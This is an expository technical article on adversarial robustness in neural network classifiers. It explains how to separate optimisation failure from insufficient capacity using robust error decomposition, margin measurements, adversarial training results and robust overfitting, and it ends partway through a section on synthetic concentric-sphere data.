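# Telling optimisation failure from insufficient capacity when a neural network is not robust

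## The possible reasons a network is not robust

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that are set by training on labelled examples. The classifier is robust if small changes to an input leave its label correct. High accuracy does not imply robustness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of unseen images correctly, but only 6.4% after one small, deliberately chosen change to each image.

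A neural network may fail to be robust for several reasons. The data may allow no robust classifier at all. The architecture, meaning the layers and connections fixed before the weights are chosen, may be unable to represent one. The training set may be too small to identify one. Or the architecture may be able to represent a robust classifier that training fails to find. Enlarging the network is unnecessary if the existing architecture can already represent a robust classifier, but if it cannot, a better training method will not make the network robust. Most of the evidence for telling these causes apart comes from image classifiers and from artificial data whose distribution the experimenters specified.

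### Margin, budget and robust error

A classifier gives every possible label a score and returns the label with the highest one. The inputs at which the winning label changes form the decision boundary. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point on this boundary, whereas the logit margin is the gap between the output scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the logit margin tenfold but does not move the decision boundary.

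Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change, in a stated norm, under which the classifier is meant to be stable. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, so each colour value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

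Robust error is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget produces a wrong label. This includes inputs the network mislabels without any change and inputs whose margin is too small for the budget. The robust generalisation gap is robust error on test points minus robust error on training points.

Researchers estimate robust error with an attack, which searches for a change to the input that causes an error. The search can miss such changes, so the measured error is a lower limit on the true error. On small networks, attacks can miss by only a little. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a pool of seven attacks on networks small enough to compute the true distance to the decision boundary exactly, and the attacks overestimated that distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

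### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Adversarial training applies the loss to the worst permitted version of each example instead. With θ for the weights, x for an input, y for its label, δ for a change and L for the loss, Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem as:

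minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training alternates between the inner maximisation, which attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights against that attack. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximisation. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving back within the budget if a step exceeds it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead, so it needs less computation.

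On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, a robust error of at least 54.2%. Results have since improved. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compares CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust of which kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. Its robust error was still about 29%.

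### Four parts of the error

Learning theory has a standard way to divide up the error of a trained network. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, start from the Bayes risk, the lowest error that any predictor could have, and add three things to it: approximation error, from the limits of the network class; statistical error, from the finite sample; and optimisation error, from the training algorithm. The same division carries over to robust error. Let f be the trained network, and write

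- R(f) for its robust error on new data from the same source, which test points estimate;
- T(f) for its robust error on the training points;
- R_any for the lowest R that any classifier at all could have;
- R_arch and T_arch for the lowest R and the lowest T that any choice of weights in the architecture gives.

Then

R(f) = R_any + (R_arch − R_any) + [(R(f) − T(f)) − (R_arch − T_arch)] + (T(f) − T_arch)

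The equation holds for every network because everything on the right cancels except R(f). It extends an identity in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), which splits ordinary error into the smallest achievable training error, an optimisation error and a generalisation error. Jiao and colleagues instead use an inequality that replaces the square bracket with twice the largest difference between training and true error across the whole class.

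R_any is the unavoidable error, which is determined by the data. If two inputs from different classes lie closer together than twice the budget, some point between them is within the budget of both. The classifier can give that point only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that this irreducible robust error exists and exceeds the ordinary Bayes error. It may be small on photographs. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) puts the lowest possible robust error for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as low as 6.3%, where an earlier method had given 18.1%. The estimate assumes a classifier with a fixed share of mistakes and places those mistakes where the fewest other inputs lie within the budget of them. It takes the true labelling as given,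 so it does not establish how much the classes overlap, and the paper leaves open whether such a classifier could be learned. Still, the gap between 6.3% and 29% suggests that the data alone do not explain the lack of robustness.

The difference R_arch − R_any is the capacity error. Capacity means the set of functions that an architecture can represent under some choice of weights, whether or not training finds those weights. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a clean example of capacity failure. Each label is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2, and the classifiers are linear, so they return the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. With 100,000 coordinates, the unweighted sum lies about 2,000 on the correct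 side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. But an attacker who moves every coordinate by 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000. A classifier that reads only one coordinate withstands the attack, but is wrong 49% of the time. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed positive constant, however many coordinates there are. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, and its robust error is close to zero. So R_any is negligible here while R_arch is not, and more data or training cannot bring a linear classifier's robust error below that constant.

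The square bracket is the finite-data error. It is the trained network's robust generalisation gap minus (R_arch − T_arch), the amount by which the training set makes the best available network look better than it is. Robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives the ratio of the two sample requirements as √d/log d in a model where each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. A related problem is robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on training points but makes test robustness worse. Robey and colleagues report that a PGD-trained network's CIFAR-10 test accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the end of training.

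The remaining difference, T(f) − T_arch, is the optimisation error, which is never negative. Much of the theory sets it to zero. Jiao and colleagues describe the classical analyses as assuming exact minimisation on the training set, and *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) divides the excess robust error into only a generalisation part and an approximation part. This is a strong assumption for neural networks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) that classifies points after seeing a few labelled examples. In this model, the weights that minimise the adversarial training loss reach the lowest possible robust error as the data grow. Gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find those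 weights, but the paper proves that a continuous-time version does in one restricted case, where training adjusts a single matrix of a small model.

Changing one of the four parts can change the others. A large architecture may be able to memorise its training points robustly, so that T_arch is zero while R_arch is 20%. If a training run stops early at 25% on training points and 30% on test points, its optimisation error is 25 points and its finite-data error is minus 15, and reducing T(f) to zero could well make the test figure worse. A large optimisation error therefore shows that the architecture could be more robust on the training points, but not that a better optimiser would improve robustness on new ones.

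### Training on the wrong objective

The formula counts mistakes, but training lowers a loss that may not track robust error. A run can therefore minimise its loss perfectly and still leave T(f) far above T_arch. This fault, called objective mismatch, deserves separate treatment because a better optimiser would not fix it.

Ordinary training shows the mismatch most plainly, because its loss ignores perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. A loss that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a network from using such patterns. To test this, they used a robust network to build an altered training set in which, as far as possible, only the patterns that network relied on still predicted the label. Ordinary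 training on the altered set produced a network with good robust accuracy on the original test images. They did not claim that this explains every adversarial example (a slightly changed input that a network gets wrong).

Adversarial training reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error, so training the weights to minimise it also pushes the error down. But the attack maximises the same bound, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error. The following numbers illustrate an example from Robey and colleagues. With ten classes, suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. Another gives the correct label 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The losses are about 2.21 and 0.71, so an attack that maximises the loss chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second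 causes a misclassification.

Training against an attack that takes little compute can leave a network far from robust to stronger attacks. Robey and colleagues trained a network against FGSM, and at the end of training it labelled 94.22% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 1.62% under 40-step PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.43%, lower than under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern and attributed it to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM generates, which a network can learn to recognise.

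The missing guarantee does not mean that training against a strong attack fails. In the same experiments, the PGD-trained network kept 39.45% accuracy against the attack that reduced the FGSM-trained one to 1.62%. Theory also suggests that failure is not inevitable. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) recounts a proof that for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, there is some data distribution on which minimising the adversarial loss does not minimise robust error. However, the known counterexample is contrived: both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius equals the budget. Frank reports that for distributions with a density, standard convex losses work exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a certain sense, roughly that any classifier between two optimal ones is also optimal. These results concern unlimited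 data and unrestricted functions, so they are weak evidence about a particular network.

### Why one robust network outweighs many failures

Capacity failure means that no choice of weights in the architecture gives the required robust error. Finding one choice that does is therefore enough to prove that capacity is sufficient. Failed training runs, however many there are, can't prove that capacity is insufficient, because they cover only the weights they passed through.

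Suppose a network has 40% robust error on its training points, and someone finds other weights for the same architecture with 25% robust error on the same points. Then T_arch is at most 25%, and optimisation failure accounts for at least 15 of the 40 percentage points. This assumes that the new weights also have lower training loss. If their loss is higher, minimising the loss would not favour them, and the fault is objective mismatch. The cause of the other 25 percentage points remains undecided. Better weights may exist that nobody has found, the architecture may allow nothing better, or the training set may contain differently labelled points too close together for any classifier to separate. Attributing any of the 25 percentage points to capacity would require an argument that covers all weights at once, such as a lower bound on the network size that the task needs.

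Training can repeatedly fail to produce a robust network even when the architecture has enough capacity for one. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used artificial data to study in-distribution adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs that lie close to a correctly classified one and that the training distribution could have produced. Their attack rate is the share of correctly classified points near which a search finds such an example. They took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and repeated the training, varying one source of chance at a time. The average attack rate was 0.22 with a new random order of training steps and 0.08 with freshly drawn data. With new starting weights it was 0.99, although the architecture was the same one that had produced the robust network.

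Complexity theory gives a general reason to distrust failed searches. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that deciding whether any weights bring the total training error below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Marro and Lombardi studied robustness in networks built from ReLU units (a common component that replaces negative values with zero). They proved that finding a perturbation that successfully attacks such a network is NP-complete. Finding weights for which no perturbation succeeds is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe to be strictly harder, even when only a single input has to be robust. Both papers treat the worst case, and networks that arise in practice may be easier, but the results rule out any general argument that suitable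 weights do not exist because gradient descent did not find them.

The asymmetry holds only if the network offered as an example is robust for the same budget and on the same data. The FGSM-trained network above would have seemed to prove sufficient capacity if it had been tested with FGSM alone. A weak attack can produce a false counterexample, so a claim of robustness needs strong attacks or, better, a proof that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget.

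### How the question arose

Mądry and colleagues made insufficient capacity a prominent explanation for why a network is not robust. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. They took this to mean that the networks needed more capacity, because a boundary that keeps a whole box around each data point on the correct side must be more complicated than one that only separates the points. This explanation is plausible, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that larger networks still tend to reach higher robust accuracy under the same training. But the small networks could have collapsed in the same way if robust weights existed and training had failed to find them.

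In 2019, Nakkiran listed three hypotheses for why training fails to produce a robust classifier. He set aside the possibility that none exists, since humans appear to classify images robustly. The first hypothesis, which he credited to Schmidt and colleagues, is that learning a robust classifier may take more data. The second, which he credited to Bubeck and colleagues, is that it may take more computation. The third, which Mądry and colleagues had supported with experiments, is that a robust classifier may have to be more complex. These hypotheses correspond to the finite-data, optimisation and capacity terms of the formula, respectively.

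He also remarked that the hypotheses overlap. If adversarial training fails although robust networks exist, one can blame computation, because gradient descent is too weak a learning algorithm, or complexity, because the networks it finds are too simple to be robust. The hypotheses overlap because "capacity" is taken to mean the functions that training tends to reach. If capacity instead means what the architecture can represent, this is an optimisation failure, provided that the training loss favours the robust weights.

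The tests that separate the causes run from the cheapest to the most demanding, roughly in this order:

1. Measure margins on training points and on test points, and compare them.
2. Train and test on one known distribution, where the best possible robust error is available for comparison and more data cost almost nothing.
3. Look for a proof that a robust classifier fits the architecture, or that none does.
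4. Vary the size and type of the network.
5. Look for a robust network of the same size by another route, such as cutting down a larger one.
6. Change the training method while the architecture stays fixed.
7. Sample weights at random instead of training them.

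## Measuring and comparing margins on training and test points

The test that takes the least compute needs no retraining. It measures a trained network's robust error on its training points, which gives T(f), and on test points, which gives an estimate of R(f). If the network fails on its training points, a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. If it fails only on test points, training found weights that are robust on the examples it used. Both conclusions depend on measuring the errors accurately, but the usual method underestimates them.

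### What an attack measures

An attack can search in two ways. A fixed-budget search, such as PGD, tries to raise the loss within the budget until the label changes, so its result for each input is a yes or a no. A smallest-perturbation search looks for the nearest input with a different label, and its result is a distance. AutoAttack contains both kinds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes two of its parts: Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size of PGD as it runs, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly replaces the decision boundary near the input with a flat approximation and moves towards it.

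PGD and FAB can both miss a harmful perturbation, so the robust error measured with PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error, and the distance FAB returns is an upper bound on the margin.

Margins are more informative than robust error at one budget because they give the robust error at every budget. Two networks may both fail on 40% of points at a budget of 8/255, although the failing points have margins near 7/255 in one and near 1/255 in the other. For this reason Liang and colleagues recommend measuring margins instead of relying on robust accuracy at a preset budget.

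They also found that AutoAttack often stops too early. They ran Auto-PGD and FAB for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and recorded when each search reached its best value. The number of iterations needed varied from image to image but usually exceeded AutoAttack's default limit, and sometimes even 500 were too few. A higher loss does not always turn a failed attack into a successful one, so stopping early may distort margins more than it distorts robust error.

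### Exact values and guaranteed bounds

For a small network of ReLU units, the margin can be computed exactly. Each unit either passes its input on or returns zero, and once this choice is fixed for every unit, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers, can represent each choice as a variable equal to 0 or 1. Solving it gives the smallest harmful perturbation over all combinations of choices. The number of combinations can double with each added unit. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations, or unit outputs. The small attack errors that Marro and Lombardi measured may therefore not carry over to large networks.

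Faster methods compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by replacing the network with a simpler function that bounds its output. Combining this bound with an attack narrows the range in which the true value can lie. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40% of the points and a verifier proves that another 45% are robust, the true robust error is between 40% and 55%. Ngnawé and colleagues note that even these methods are hard to apply to architectures such as wide residual networks, the large image classifiers common in robustness research.

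### Masked gradients

A weak attack can make a failing network look robust, as FGSM did in the experiments of Robey and colleagues. More steps usually make an attack stronger, but they don't help when the gradient gives no useful direction, a problem called masked or obfuscated gradients. Large output scores (logits) alone can cause it. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and with a logit margin of 200, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, even if the decision boundary is close. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that many published defences relied on obfuscated gradients and failed against later attacks.

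Some results in Wu and Yu's *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) look like a case of this. They attacked MNIST networks with 1,000 steps of PGD in the ℓ2 norm. One ordinarily trained convolutional network (a type that scans small filters across an image) kept 88.72% accuracy at a budget of 1.5 and 87.52% at 2.0, while another, LeNet, fell from 44.36% to 22.64%. If 87.52% of points had margins above 2.0 in the first network, the average margin would be at least 0.8752 × 2.0, or about 1.75, but Wu and Yu estimated it at 1.01. The mismatch isn't proof, because their estimate may be too low. Still, accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows is a reason to try an attack that uses no gradients, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack, which tries random changes.

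### Input margins and logit margins

Measuring an input margin takes a long search, while the logit margin is available as soon as the network has classified the input. The logit margin can replace the input margin only under certain conditions.

The last layer of a classifier is linear. It receives a list of features from the earlier layers and computes each label's score as a weighted sum of them. In the space of features, the distance from a point to the boundary between labels i and j is therefore

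(score of i − score of j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where w_i and w_j are the weights for the two labels, and the norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the distance. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. How that distance relates to the distance in input space depends on the earlier layers, which may stretch some regions and compress others.

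Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger input margin. They proved that this holds exactly when, for every budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates robust inputs from non-robust ones. If the input with the larger logit margin has the smaller input margin, then at a budget between the two input margins it is not robust but the other input is, so no threshold can put both on the correct side.

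They tested the property on 19 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They estimated the input margins with FAB and compared the two orderings by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks, and between 0.74 and 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 networks. A value of 0.75 means that seven pairs in eight are in the same order.

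The other two CIFAR-10 networks scored only 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that directly enlarge input margins. A logit threshold that caught 95% of their non-robust inputs also flagged about 83% of the robust ones, compared with 13% to 33% for the remaining CIFAR-10 networks. High robustness did not guarantee consistency, since the network that scored 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, while one with only 36.91% scored 0.75.

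These correlations support using logit margins to choose which inputs to attack first, but not comparing training points with test points by logit margin alone. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the correlation on test points, and training directly changes the scores of training points, so a training point and a test point with the same logit margin may have different input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training may destroy margin consistency, because the features of all inputs in a class move towards a single point. To compare logit margins across the two sets, one would first have to measure input margins on a sample from each and check that the same relation holds in both.

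### Measuring both sets in the same way

Robust training and test errors are comparable only if they are measured on the same weights with the same attack, budget and stopping rule. Even the implementation of the attack matters. Rice and colleagues measured the robust test error of one network as 42.3% with another group's implementation of PGD and 43.2% with their own.

The training error that software prints during a run is usually unsuitable for comparison with test error, because it averages over weights that were still changing, and often over images that the training program had randomly cropped or flipped. For a fair comparison, one should save the weights and then attack unaltered images from the training and test sets. Using fewer images makes the measured gap less precise. With 1,000 images from each set and robust errors near 50%, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage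 points.

Misclassified points need the same treatment in the training and test sets. Some studies define the margin as the distance at which the prediction changes, whether or not the prediction was correct. A confidently misclassified test image then has a large margin, which hides part of the gap between training and test margins. Setting the margin of misclassified points to zero avoids this.

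Even a carefully matched comparison can mislead if the attack is weak. Suppose the true robust errors are 30% on training points and 50% on test points. If the network has learned to resist a particular attack on its training points, that attack might find errors of 10% on training points and 45% on test points. Both figures are lower bounds on the true errors, but the measured gap is 35 points instead of 20. Strengthening the attack is therefore as important on the training points as on the test points.

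### What each pattern implies

| Robust error on training points | Robust error on test points | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The architecture can be robust on these training points, and training found weights that make it so | Whether more data would help, or whether the architecture or the data allow nothing better on new points |
| High | High | The network fails even on the examples used in training | Whether the cause is optimisation, capacity, the training objective or the data |
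| Low | Low | The network is robust at this budget, if the attack was strong enough | Whether a stronger attack would find more errors |

It would be surprising for error to be high on training points but low on test points. This usually means that the two errors were measured differently, or that the training set contains more wrong labels or harder images than the test set.

High robust error on both the training and test sets can come from either optimisation failure or insufficient capacity. A robust training error of 40% could mean that no weights in the architecture give less than 40%, or that some weights give zero and training did not find them. The small networks that collapsed in Mądry and colleagues' experiments had high robust error on both sets.

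A simple distance check can rule out the data as a cause of the training error. If no two training points with different labels lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is robust on the entire training set. The check does not show that the architecture can represent such a classifier.

Low training error with high test error rules out a failure to fit the training set, so a better search for weights with low training loss is unlikely to help. This pattern doesn't prove that a larger training set would solve the problem, since the architecture may still be unable to represent any classifier that is robust on new points.

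### Networks with narrow margins on both sets

Ordinary training typically gives narrow margins on both sets. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured margins in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph collection ImageNet. They used DeepFool, a fast search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and confined each search to one band of spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. The margins on training and test images were very similar in every band. Since ordinary training does not reward wide margins even on the training images, this result suggests that the training objective is responsible for the narrow margins, though it does not rule out a lack of capacity.

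They found the same similarity in adversarially trained networks, which is harder to reconcile with the large robust generalisation gaps that others have reported. The method may explain some of the difference. A search within one frequency band can miss a closer boundary elsewhere, so margins that are similar within each band may still differ overall. The margins were also distances to any change of prediction, so misclassified test images counted as if they were correct. Finally, the CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 50 passes through the data (epochs), and the robust generalisation gap tends to grow late in training.

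A single summary statistic, such as the minimum margin, can hide a loss of robustness on both training and test points. Wu and Yu trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate the zeros from the ones in MNIST. Soudry and colleagues had proved that, on linearly separable data, gradient descent on losses such as the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the largest minimum margin. The minimum margin rose throughout training, but the average margin fell on both training and test images, and it kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

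The minimum margin can rise while the average falls. Suppose 99 training points have a margin of 1 and one point has a margin of 0.05. Moving the boundary away from the closest point might raise its margin to 0.2 and reduce all the others to 0.3. The minimum would quadruple, but the average would drop from 0.99 to 0.30, and the robust error at a budget of 0.5 would rise from 1% to 100%. A comparison of training and test points should therefore use the whole distribution of margins, or at least the share above the budget.

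Wu and Yu saw the same trend in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the margins. They then retrained the networks with an extra loss term that favours a larger average margin. In a fully connected network, the estimated average margin rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 rose from 9.95% to 35.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 54.04% to 50.36%. The same architecture could therefore be more robust than ordinary training had made it, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the roughly 26 points of robust error that retraining removed. The retrained network still failed on about 64% of the images at that budget, and the cause of those failures is still unknown.

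### Networks that are robust only on their training points

Adversarial training can produce wide margins on training points and narrow ones on test points. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network fitted the training set almost completely even under attack, so it had enough capacity for that set and the optimisation had succeeded. Its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on training images, though it still labelled about 87% of clean test images correctly. On MNIST, the same approach gave a robust test accuracy of around 90%, with a small gap between training and test.

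To explain the gap, Schmidt and colleagues studied a model in which they could calculate how much data robustness requires. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is y times a fixed vector θ\* plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ\* has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

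A single labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses the weights w = yx and returns the sign of w · x′ for a new input x′. The noise in each weight is larger than the signal, but over many coordinates the noise mostly cancels and the signal adds up. An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to ε prevents this cancellation by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is large because the weights are noisy.

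Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attacker can then use the remaining noise to shift the score by about εσd/√n, while the useful part of the score is about d. The shift is smaller than the useful part once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for a robust error of at most 1% when ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

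They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ\* is drawn from a Gaussian distribution and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. With so few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ\* is smaller than ε, so the attacker can cancel everything that the examples reveal about the two classes. A larger network or a better optimiser would not help, because the training set does not contain enough information.

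The model also shows how the gap in margins closes. Take d = 10,000, σ = 5, a budget of 1/4 and a vector θ\* whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The ℓ∞ margin of a linear classifier is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A test point has an average score of d. A training point has an average score of d + σ²d/n, because its own noise is part of the weights. These formulas give the following approximate values, which are a calculation and not an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues:

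| Training examples | Average margin on training points | Average margin on test points | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.25 | about half |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.66 | almost zero |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.99 | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.00 | almost zero |

When trained on one example, the classifier is extremely robust on that example but fails against attacks on new points. The weights θ\* give an average margin of 1 on both training and test points, so the architecture is not the cause. Adding training data lowers the training margin and raises the test margin until the two are equal.

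The amount of data needed also depends on the architecture. Schmidt and colleagues' second model has coordinates that are all +1 or −1, much like those in Nakkiran's example. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning algorithm. A classifier with the rounding step from Nakkiran's example needed no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. A large gap on a given training set can therefore shrink with a better-suited architecture as well as with more data. It is unproven whether photographs resemble the Gaussian model closely enough for its lower bound to apply.

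### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues made robust overfitting widely known in 2020. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, reducing the step size after epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first reduction. It then rose to 51.4%, even though the robust training loss kept falling substantially.

The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The figures below are for ℓ∞ attacks, and the final errors are averages over the last five epochs.

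| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from training a published network further, and the final error varied a lot between epochs. On CIFAR-10, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

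Better optimisation clearly does harm in robust overfitting. Training reached weights with a robust test error of 43.2%, then continued to weights with a lower training loss but a higher robust test error. A faster optimiser would have reached those worse weights sooner. In the formula from the previous section, T(f) fell, but the finite-data error rose by more.

Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which an FGSM-trained network resists only FGSM. Attacking the training points with PGD reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, in which the network does become more robust on those points. This attack will therefore tell the two problems apart when a network has a low training error and a high test error under FGSM.

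### How to reduce the gap

Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training when error on a separate validation set was lowest. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to choose the stopping point for a smaller residual network and got a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing it with the test set gave 46.7%, so the small validation set was sufficient.

Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods at the time. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust error, seemed far better than standard PGD training because its published robust test error on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues stopped both methods at their best checkpoints and used the same attack, TRADES had an error of 45.0% and PGD training 43.2%. Comparisons between training methods therefore need the same stopping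 rule, as do comparisons between training and test points.

Other standard remedies for overfitting were less effective than early stopping. When the smaller network was trained to the end, its robust test error was at least 53.0% with penalties on large weights, 48.8% with a patch of each image blanked out, and 49.1% with pairs of images and their labels blended. Weight averaging, a related technique, uses a running average of the weights instead of their latest values. This average changes more slowly, which can reduce the late rise in test error.

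Rice and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding 500,000 unlabelled images, to which an ordinary classifier had assigned labels. The lowest robust test error fell to 40.2%, about 6.5 percentage points below the error with early stopping alone. But the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1% at the end of training, so the gain also required early stopping.

When no more photographs are available, a generative model can learn to produce images that resemble the training set, and adversarial training then uses them alongside the originals. Generated images can reduce the gap only as far as they resemble real images and have correct labels.

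Later results suggest that the gains can be large. Ngnawé and colleagues list CIFAR-10 networks from several years that have the same depth and width (WideResNet-28-10). Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.92% for one published in 2019, 60.73% for one from 2021 and 67.31% for one from 2023. The two later networks used generated images, but their training differed in other ways too, so the 12-point rise can't be attributed to generated images alone. The rise does suggest that size did not limit the 2019 network to 54.92%.

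A larger training set is harder to fit, so robust training error tends to rise as robust test error falls, and small networks may never learn some of the points. If the two errors meet at a high value, a shortage of data no longer explains the failure, and the cause must lie in the architecture, the training or the data distribution. Real photographs run out before we can be sure the errors have met, but an artificial distribution can provide unlimited fresh samples.

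## Training and testing on one known distribution

Nobody knows the distribution behind a collection of photographs. The test images may differ in kind from the training images, and some may have no clear label. An experimenter who specifies the distribution can remove these doubts. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution in which every point has a known label and some classifier is robust, so that R_any is zero.
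2. Train on newly drawn samples at every step, so that no training point appears twice.
3. Estimate the ordinary error on a large new sample.
4. Search near correctly classified points for errors, without letting the search leave the distribution.

An error found in the fourth step is an in-distribution adversarial example. It can't be caused by distribution shift, because the training distribution could have produced that point, or by reuse of training points, because each was used only once. The cause must be the architecture, the training procedure, the objective or the number of samples. The number of samples remains a possible cause because, in high dimensions, even millions of training points leave most of the distribution far from any example.

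### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) ran this test on two concentric spheres in n dimensions. Each input has length 1 or 1.3 with equal probability and is labelled by its length. To draw an input, they sampled a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers and rescaled it to the chosen length, which makes every direction equally likely.

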